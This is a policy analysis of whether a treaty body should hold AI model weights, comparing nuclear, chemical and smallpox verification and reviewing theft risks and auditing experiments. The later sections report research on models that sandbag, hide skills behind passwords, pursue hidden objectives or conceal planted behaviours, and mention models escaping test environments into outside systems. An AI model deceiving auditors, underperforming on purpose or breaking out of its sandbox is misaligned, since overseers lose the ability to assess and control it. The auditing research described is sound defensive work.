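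### Measuring a secret through a box

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together on the Trilateral Initiative, in which the two countries considered letting the agency verify that plutonium from their dismantled warheads never went back into weapons. Some of the plutonium was still in the form of warhead parts, whose shape, mass and exact composition were secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help other states acquire weapons, so the two countries could hardly share those details with an international staff.

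The engineers put a computer between the detector and the inspector, an arrangement known as an information barrier. Detectors pick up neutrons and gamma rays from a closed container, and a computer inside a shielded box compares the readings with limits that both sides have agreed. The inspector sees only a few lights, green for yes and red for no. They show whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade (less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239), and whether there is more than an agreed minimum mass. The box keeps the measurements hidden and then erases them.

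Both the host and the inspectors need to trust the box that measures the warhead. The host worries that the box will leak secrets, so it wants to build the box and keep it after it has been near a warhead. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged the box to show a pass every time. Random selection makes rigging easier to catch. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes and has rigged one. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. The cheat works only if they choose the rigged box for the measurement, a chance of 1 in 10. If the host rigs two or more, the inspectors are certain to find at least one.

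Under the initiative, the plutonium would have stayed in American and Russian stores while the agency checked containers and seals. Engineers built working prototypes, but the governments never signed an agreement to use them. The initiative is therefore good evidence that inspectors can measure a secret object without revealing it, but weak evidence that states will accept the result.

Remote enclave testing would put a similar barrier around an AI model. As with the plutonium box, inspectors would get answers only to the questions that both sides chose in advance. AI models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem nuclear engineers never faced because plutonium emits the same neutrons whether or not a detector is present.

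### Chemical samples and the rules on secrecy

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has never kept a country's arsenal. States with chemical weapons stored them and destroyed them in their own plants while inspectors watched. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that member states had declared.

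Inspectors who watch a declared stock being destroyed have evidence that it is gone, but they still may not know whether the country had more. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but an international investigation concluded that its government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

The OPCW does hold samples. Usually, the inspected state's staff take the sample while the inspectors watch, and the state can keep part of it. The inspectors analyse it on the spot if they can. If they have to send it away, the OPCW's director-general chooses at least two designated laboratories, which work separately. Each laboratory also gets control samples that look the same but contain either nothing of interest or a known chemical, to test whether it can tell them apart. A government that disputes the result then has to explain why two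 laboratories made the same mistake, and it can analyse its own portion. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018, designated laboratories confirmed the nerve agent that British scientists had identified.

The convention also has a Confidentiality Annex, because chemical companies were afraid of losing trade secrets. Staff see only what they need for their work and sign personal secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave. Inspectors collect only the information their task requires. A commission settles disputes between states over breaches. However, the annex exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its own staff. A chemical company might accept that risk for the layout of a production line, but an AI developer seems much less likely to accept it for model weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Hackers have also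 already shown an interest in the OPCW.

At sensitive sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must still show that it is complying. The host can cover equipment, put papers away and let inspectors enter only a set number of rooms, which they choose at random. It can also limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present, which is a simple information barrier. It can log off computers too, which would leave inspectors at an AI site with little to examine.

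Managed access was designed largely for challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice. No state has ever demanded one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that governments hesitate to demand inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger AI inspections automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation.

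### Two freezers of smallpox

Biology offers the closest match to model weights, because a virus makes copies of itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, but the World Health Organization (WHO) has overseen collections of smallpox virus for decades. After declaring the disease eradicated in 1980, the WHO asked laboratories to destroy their samples or transfer them. By 1984, only two authorised collections were left, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to Vector, a state laboratory in Siberia, in 1994.

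The WHO supervises the known stocks of smallpox virus but doesn't hold them. Two national institutes do, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams visit them about every two years to check safety and security, and a WHO committee reviews their research plans. No other laboratory may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome. This is probably the closest any international body has come to supervising something dangerous that can be copied.

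In 1996, the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, recommended destroying the smallpox virus collections on 30 June 1999. Shortly before that date, it allowed them to be kept until 2002, and in 2002 it extended the permission without setting a new date. Supporters of destruction argue that an accident or theft could bring back a disease that killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Opponents say that scientists need the virus to develop drugs and vaccines in case someone else has a secret supply.

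They have some reason to worry. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after he moved to the United States that the Soviet Union had made smallpox by the tonne as a weapon while it hosted one of the two authorised collections. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom on a US government research campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. A biosafety visit can confirm that the declared virus is in a particular, well-guarded freezer, but it cannot rule out undeclared stocks elsewhere.

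Destroying every vial of smallpox would no longer rule out its return. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Similarly, after a model's weights are deleted, anyone with the data, chips and method can train a comparable model, at a cost that keeps falling.

### When states did hand over the dangerous thing itself

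International bodies have mostly held samples, or material like reactor fuel that is of little use in a bomb without further processing, but there have been exceptions. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council put Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material under the IAEA's "exclusive control, for custody and removal". The agency had the country's highly enriched uranium flown to Russia by early 1994. Syria let foreign ships remove its chemicals while it was under threat of American air strikes, and an American vessel destroyed the most dangerous of them at sea.

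Libya's case is the most relevant to weights because it involved information. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, it handed over warhead drawings it had bought from a smuggling network. The IAEA sealed the drawings, and they went to the United States in January 2004. Swiss investigators later found electronic files of bomb designs on computers belonging to members of the same network. Sealing Libya's set could not secure copies that already existed.

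All three governments had lost a war or feared one, and the assets went to states that already had better ones. The United States learned little about building warheads from Libya's drawings. But a leading AI developer's weights would be valuable to almost any state that offered to hold them. None of these cases is a precedent for a strong country voluntarily depositing something it still relies on.

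Strong countries have usually preferred to watch each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, checking every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections worked because missiles had to leave by truck, but model weights can be sent over a data line.

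In a database of 33 treaties, agreements between two parties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while agreements with many members used an institution's inspectors about 47 per cent of the time. Based on that record, a treaty between only the United States and China would most likely have no neutral staff to hold a copy of the weights.

### How far weights resemble plutonium

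The nuclear comparison is weakest on counting. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how each nuclear site measures and lists all its material, and how the IAEA compares the lists with its own measurements. The underlying sum is

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a store starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 506, then 4 kilograms are missing and somebody has to explain why. This kind of accounting would not detect the copying of a file of model weights, because the original stays in place and the recorded quantities don't change.

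Nuclear accounting has limits too. Japan's unfinished reprocessing plant at Rokkasho could separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A measuring error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs, so the IAEA also relies on seals and cameras. Still, weighing the plutonium puts some limit on how much could go missing unnoticed. For AI, Krawec's counterpart to the nuclear inventory is a confidential list of the hardware in each data center. Chips can at least be counted, but Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list.

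Samples behave differently as well. A speck of plutonium shows what kind of material a plant has handled and is far too small to make a bomb. A few hundred weights are just as harmless, and they could help with one finding, that the model in use is the one the developer declared. Suppose a developer has changed 1 per cent of a model's weights, and inspectors compare 500 randomly chosen ones with the declared file. The chance that they miss every change is

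0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1 per cent. But those 500 numbers reveal nothing about whether the model can help someone design a pathogen. To learn that, an examiner has to run the whole model, and a copy that can do this is everything a thief would want.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that chemical inspectors check whether a banned substance is present, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Honest experts may disagree about that judgment. A second laboratory could repeat the test, but this would not settle what counts as dangerous.

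Recruiting people to make those judgements would also be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service. If an AI inspectorate had similar terms, its inspectors would learn the secrets of several companies and then have to find new jobs, quite possibly at a rival company.

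Custody may make destruction harder to confirm than anything else a treaty body has to verify. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 that each would get rid of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium. When the United States later decided to dilute its share and bury it, Russia objected that someone could recover the plutonium, and suspended the agreement in 2016. Both governments still knew where the plutonium was, whereas a host state could not be sure where model weights were after a treaty body had held them.

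## Theft and leaks at AI companies and international organisations

Developers' own copies of their weights can also be stolen or leaked, so the danger of custody depends partly on whether a treaty body could guard weights at least as well as developers do. The evidence includes a widely used security scale, a few leaks and thefts at AI companies, and a longer record of break-ins at international organisations.

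### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the scale usually used to rate the security of model weights. Each of the scale's five levels describes the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
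| 1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level adds safeguards to the one below. At level 2, the developer encrypts the weights and keeps them on guarded servers. At level 3, only a few people can access the weights, and only through software designed to make copying difficult. At level 4, the developer isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

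RAND lists 38 routes by which someone could steal weights. One is through an extra, less secure copy of sensitive data, and another is through access that the organisation has approved. A treaty body's copy could open both routes. RAND also warns that its experts may have underestimated the threat, because most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

A store holding the best models of several rival developers would be a top-priority target, so it would need level 5. That level is still being worked out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which describes attackers with expertise years ahead of public research, is a first revision, and IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach it. The store's location matters too, because a treaty body would have to put it in some country. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and it notes that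 protecting weights is much harder where the local intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil.

### Where leading developers stand in 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

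That objection to the exact grade is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic could keep out a determined state. According to Faisal, the company said in its August risk report that its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

A treaty body might protect model weights better than AI companies do because its job is simpler. Rosen says stronger security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models, but a treaty body would have no new models to develop and no customers to serve.

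For example, suppose the body runs a model on a machine that can send out only 1,000 bytes a second, or roughly 200 words. That is plenty for reading test answers. To send out the one-terabyte model from the earlier example, the machine would need

10¹² bytes ÷ 10³ bytes per second = 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years.

A company with millions of users could not run its service through such a narrow connection, though it could keep retired models behind one. The limit also would not stop someone from carrying the drive out of the building, so the body would still depend on its guards and staff.

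### What has leaked from AI companies

The two best-known leaks of weights both came from copies that a developer had shared with outsiders. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. RAND cites both leaks and counts at least one of them, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. A treaty body would probably be more careful than an early customer, but the developer would still depend on people it had not hired to keep the weights secure.

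Insiders have also taken secrets other than weights. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Outsiders have taken secrets too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

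In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had been using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had access to it for roughly two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the route the day it discovered the problem, and nobody took any weights. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Entering a company's network is still far short of taking a terabyte of weights out of it.

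Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, they train another model on large numbers of its answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models. Storing the weights securely cannot prevent this, because the answers come from the service that customers use. But distillation still requires a training run, which a treaty might limit, whereas a stolen model is ready to use.

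There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring because, according to RAND, most long-running state intrusions go undiscovered for years. The public cases are more useful for understanding how weights leak than for estimating how often they do.

### Break-ins at international organisations

State attackers have targeted international organisations for decades. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The organisation was then working on the Salisbury poisoning and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Dutch government expelled the men and made the case public that October. Russia denied the accusation.

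In June 2022, Dutch intelligence said it had stopped a Russian intelligence officer with a false Brazilian identity from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Hackers broke into the court's systems in September 2023, and the court later concluded that their aim was espionage. It reported a second sophisticated attack in June 2025, but did not say at the time who was responsible or what, if anything, they had taken.

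In November 2012, hackers published contact details they had stolen from an old server at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The details were those of experts who worked with the agency. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said he did not think the hackers had taken confidential inspection data. The agency kept such data separately, which probably helped. An AI treaty body would likewise need to keep its model weights separate from its ordinary office network.

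In 2019, hackers got into dozens of servers at the United Nations' offices in Geneva and Vienna. The UN did not publicly confirm the attack until The New Humanitarian, a news agency, published details from a confidential UN report in January 2020. In 2021, the UN confirmed that intruders had entered parts of its network that April. Because of the UN's legal immunity, ordinary disclosure laws did not force it to report breaches. A treaty that gives a body custody of weights should therefore require that body to tell the owner promptly about any breach.

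None of these organisations was guarding anything like a frontier model, and they had ordinary office networks with thousands of users. A small, isolated store of weights should be harder to steal from. But Dutch intelligence, not the organisation under attack, stopped both Russian operations in The Hague. An AI treaty body would probably also rely on its host's intelligence services, and some members would not trust those services.

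### Inspectors who worked for their governments

Member states sometimes misuse an international organisation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. It had few specialists of its own and borrowed people and intelligence from governments. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported, citing American officials and documents, that US intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years and used them to listen to the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM.

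Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and the reports made that complaint much harder to dismiss. UNSCOM's inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never went back. The UN replaced the commission a year later with one that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments.

The spying at UNSCOM took place during visits, so it is evidence against sending inspectors as well as against custody. It shows that guards and encryption would offer weights in custody little protection against a member state that supplies the staff. Under the MIRI draft agreement, American and Chinese intelligence services may receive the technical body's information, so a state might not need to place an agent.

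### What a stolen model could do now

The harm that a theft could cause has grown as models have become more capable. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

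A thief with one of those models could try to find the same weaknesses without telling anyone. The two companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, but a thief with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it without the companies' filters and monitoring. The move to new standards will also come too late for some data. According to Faisal, the NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

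If a developer sent its weights to a treaty body over a line protected by a weak encryption method, an eavesdropper could record the encrypted file and perhaps decrypt it years later. Sending the weights on a drive with a guarded courier would be safer.

In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest skills at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for cyber operations, but the company found no malicious activity on Fable and Mythos, which have additional safeguards. If those safeguards are part of the reason, stolen weights would give attackers abilities they have so far had trouble using.

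Secrecy has limits. The joint statement notes that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A theft may therefore bring forward by months a danger that would have arrived anyway. Those months could still matter a great deal while banks and governments are replacing their cryptography.

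A treaty that bans large training runs would make theft more tempting, because a state that wants a stronger model could no longer train one legally. A stolen model needs no training run for inspectors to detect and can work on one large server. Scher and Thiergart regard well-resourced states as the main threat to such an agreement. If the treaty body held model weights, a state that stole them could use them to break the treaty.

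A treaty body that tested a model's dangerous abilities on its own machines would also take over the developer's problem of keeping the model under control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* then described three cases in which a Claude model under test had gained access to real organisations' systems.

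### An illustrative risk sum

A simple calculation shows how a central store changes the risk. The percentages are invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that five developers each have one important model, and each runs a 5 per cent risk of losing it to thieves in a given year. The expected number of models lost is

5 × 0.05 = 0.25 a year.

Now a treaty body takes a copy of all five. It has a 10 per cent yearly risk of a theft, independent of the developers' risks, and a thief who gets in takes everything. A given model stays safe only if neither its developer nor the store loses it, a chance of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The expected number of different models lost becomes

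5 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.725 a year,

almost three times as many. If the store's yearly risk is s, the general formula is

5 × (1 − 0.95 × (1 − s)) = 0.25 + 4.75s.

| Store's yearly risk | Expected models lost | Increase over no store |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.725 | 190% |
| 5% | 0.488 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.298 | 19% |
| 0.5% | 0.274 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.255 | 1.9% |

A store exactly as secure as the developers, at 5 per cent, nearly doubles the expected loss. So matching the developers' security isn't enough if they keep their own copies. To add less than a tenth to the original 0.25, the store's risk must be below

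0.025 ÷ 4.75 ≈ 0.5 per cent a year,

or about one theft in 190 years. No organisation has a long enough record with frontier models to demonstrate that.

The store also raises the chance that all five developers lose their models in the same year from 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million, to at least 1 in 10. The expected number of losses does not reflect this difference. A state that stole all five models could combine their strengths and compare their weaknesses.

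The result depends on the assumption that thefts are independent, though perhaps not heavily. A flaw in widely used software could expose the developers and the store at the same time, so some thefts would overlap. Even if every developer's loss fell in a year when the store was also robbed, the expected loss would be 5 × 0.10 = 0.5, still twice the original figure. The risk also accumulates over time. A store with a 1 per cent yearly risk has a chance of about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent, of losing its contents within ten years. Deleting old copies promptly would reduce this risk, but it would also remove the long-term evidence that is one of the main reasons for custody.

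### When a store could replace weaker ones

The calculation changes if the store replaces the developers' copies. The expected loss is then 5s, which is lower than 0.25 whenever s, the store's risk, is below 5 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.05, a fifth of the original. The store only has to be more secure than the developers, and an isolated vault with few staff might well be.

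Replacing a developer's copy with one held by the treaty body makes most sense when the developer no longer runs the model, as with old checkpoints that a treaty requires someone to keep, and when the developer's security is poor. If one developer has a 20 per cent risk of theft or leaks, moving only its retired model to a store with a 2 per cent risk cuts the risk to that model by nine-tenths, while better-protected developers keep theirs. Splitting the decryption key would lower the risk further as long as the copy stays encrypted.

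The weak point is that the treaty body cannot fully verify that the developer has deleted its own copies. If the developer still has a forgotten backup, the store holds an additional copy rather than the only one. For models in daily use, the store would have to run the developer's whole service, with the same kinds of staff and network connections that make developers' copies hard to protect.

### The risk from inspectors on site

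Defenders of custody can reply that inspectors on the developer's premises add risk too. In the illustrative sum, if visits add an independent 0.5 per cent yearly risk of theft at each developer, the expected loss is

5 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.995) ≈ 0.274,

exactly the same as with a store at 0.5 per cent. On-site review is therefore safer on this measure only if the risk from visits to each developer is smaller than the risk at the store. It does keep the losses separate, because a corrupt inspector at one company doesn't gain the models of the other four.

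Visits by inspectors are probably less risky than custody of the weights. Inspectors cannot memorise a terabyte of numbers, and the developer can supply the computers, search their bags and watch them work. Their opportunity ends when they leave, whereas stored weights are exposed every day to staff whom the developer cannot supervise. Still, visits give an intelligence service a reason to be in the building, as UNSCOM showed, and an inspector could help someone else to get in later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that verification without enough restraint could compromise the information it is meant to protect.

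Inspectors are more likely to carry away ideas than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques that improve a model. A developer can limit what inspectors see, but each restriction may also limit what they find. Custody doesn't avoid the problem, because the treaty body needs the model's code to run the weights, and the code reveals some of the same techniques. The body's staff could study the code for years, whereas visiting inspectors would see it for a few days with the developer's engineers in the room.

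## Experiments on what auditors can find with different levels of access

A treaty body would take on the security risks of custody mainly to learn whether a model has a forbidden capability or behaviour. Since 2024, researchers have measured how well auditors can detect these. They train a model to hide a skill, a secret or a bad habit, and then count how often people or AI agents discover it. Unlike an inspector of a real model, the researchers already know the right answer.

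Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, separate exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the skill. Nobody can rule that out by trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

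(10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than there are particles in the observable universe.

### What auditors can do without a copy

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should be able to do more than send prompts. With white-box access, auditors can study and retrain the model, and can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which the weights don't contain.

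"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" compares the levels of access an auditor can have to a model. With "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any procedure on the model indirectly but can't copy the weights, which is the only ability that full white-box access adds. The paper lists ten techniques for examining a model, from simple test questions to retraining, and de facto white-box access permits all ten. If this is right, a visiting inspector with good enough terms of access could run any test that a treaty body could run on its own copy.

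That classification isn't based on measurements, though, and the interface it assumes is hard to build. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and they call the design of a secure and flexible interface an open research problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the more general point that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system. Generous access can therefore gradually become possession unless someone controls what information the auditor takes away.

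### Retraining brings hidden skills back

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the skill without the password by training the models a little further. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also recover hidden performance on other kinds.

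The method was less reliable when the examples were poor. When nobody could supply good answers but someone could recognise them, rewarding the model's better attempts often still worked. The need for good examples is awkward for a treaty body, because few of its own staff may have the skills it worries about most.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, directly compared prompting with retraining. They started from a model with 8 billion weights that scored 70 per cent on a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge with dangerous uses, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. They applied eight methods meant to remove such knowledge, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one model released by other researchers, for 65 models in all. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompting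 and six kinds of change to the model's weights or internal activity. The table gives the scores for four of the removal methods.

| Removal method | After removal | After the best prompting | After the best internal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

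An inspector who could only send prompts to the first model would have reported that it knew almost nothing about the subject, yet retraining restored nearly all of its original score. The last method held up better against retraining, but its model struggled to write fluently. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining methods did at least as well as the best prompting method. It also matched or beat a separate set of unpublished prompting methods from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 models. No retraining run took more than 16 steps.

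These results are a little weaker than they look. All 65 models were made from the same small model, and eight checkpoints from one removal method don't amount to eight independent tests. A host state could also object that retraining had taught the model biology instead of uncovering what it already knew. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in earlier retraining research. Sixteen steps are too few to teach the model much, but a careful treaty body would also apply the same retraining to a model it knew lacked this knowledge, for comparison.

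The treaty body would also have a reason to do the retraining itself. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that researchers often report that defences against retraining last for thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that the best ones last only several hundred. Inspectors could do this without taking the weights away, by retraining a temporary copy on the developer's machines and watching the developer delete it, provided the agreement gives them enough computing time.

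### Human teams looking for hidden goals and skills

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the way its answers were scored, and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

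The game is some evidence for white-box access, but the teams that received the weights also received the training data, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two. A treaty body that stored only a checkpoint would have no training data to search. Only one team was limited to queries, so skill or luck could also explain the result. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the query-only team.

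The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. The game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, concealed part of their ability, and the other three were normal apart from some harmless quirks. A blue team of similar size received the raw weights of all five and had to identify which were sandbagging.

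In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and study internal activity, but could not retrain them. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could retrain the models on a few worked examples. To classify a model correctly, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for a sandbagger and at 50 per cent or less for a normal model.

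| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. It was also almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was in effect the small model the team had been using as a trusted reference, altered to look bigger. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and read its ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

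The blue team's score of two out of five doesn't prove much, since someone tossing a coin for each model would do no better half the time. But the team had the files on its own machines, as a treaty body with custody would, and it still wrongly flagged two models and cleared one it should have flagged.

Retraining led the team to the right verdict on Cedar. A single worked example restored Cedar's full performance, and the improvement was large enough to convince the team. The team ran out of time before it could retrain any model on the hacking exercises, so it missed Oak. When the researchers retrained Oak on those exercises after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have been enough to catch it.

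Retraining was a much better way to measure ability than to prove deceit. It raised Oak's score on a science test by 35 points, but it also raised a normal model's score by 10, and the password that unlocked Oak's hidden ability added only 13. The 35-point jump therefore overstated what Oak had concealed. A treaty that bans a capability could still be enforced despite this, because the body would only need to show that the model can do the forbidden task after modest retraining. Its case would be weaker if it had to accuse a state of rigging the model.

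Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's procedures on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. One person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two normal models. In the British institute's practice round, which used simpler models, the blue team also accused no normal models, but it confidently identified only one of the two sandbaggers.

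### Asking better questions or looking inside

Auditing games with human players are slow, and the same people can't replay one once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore began building AI agents to do the auditing, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes them. Sheshadri and colleagues later used an agent to compare tools on a large scale. They planted 14 behaviours in an open model with 70 billion weights, including flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained every model not to admit to its behaviour.

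The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or

56 × 16 × 13 = 11,648 investigations.

The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each audit. With ordinary chat alone, it named the planted behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools, all black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised that to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall. One that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the altered models produced confessions to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

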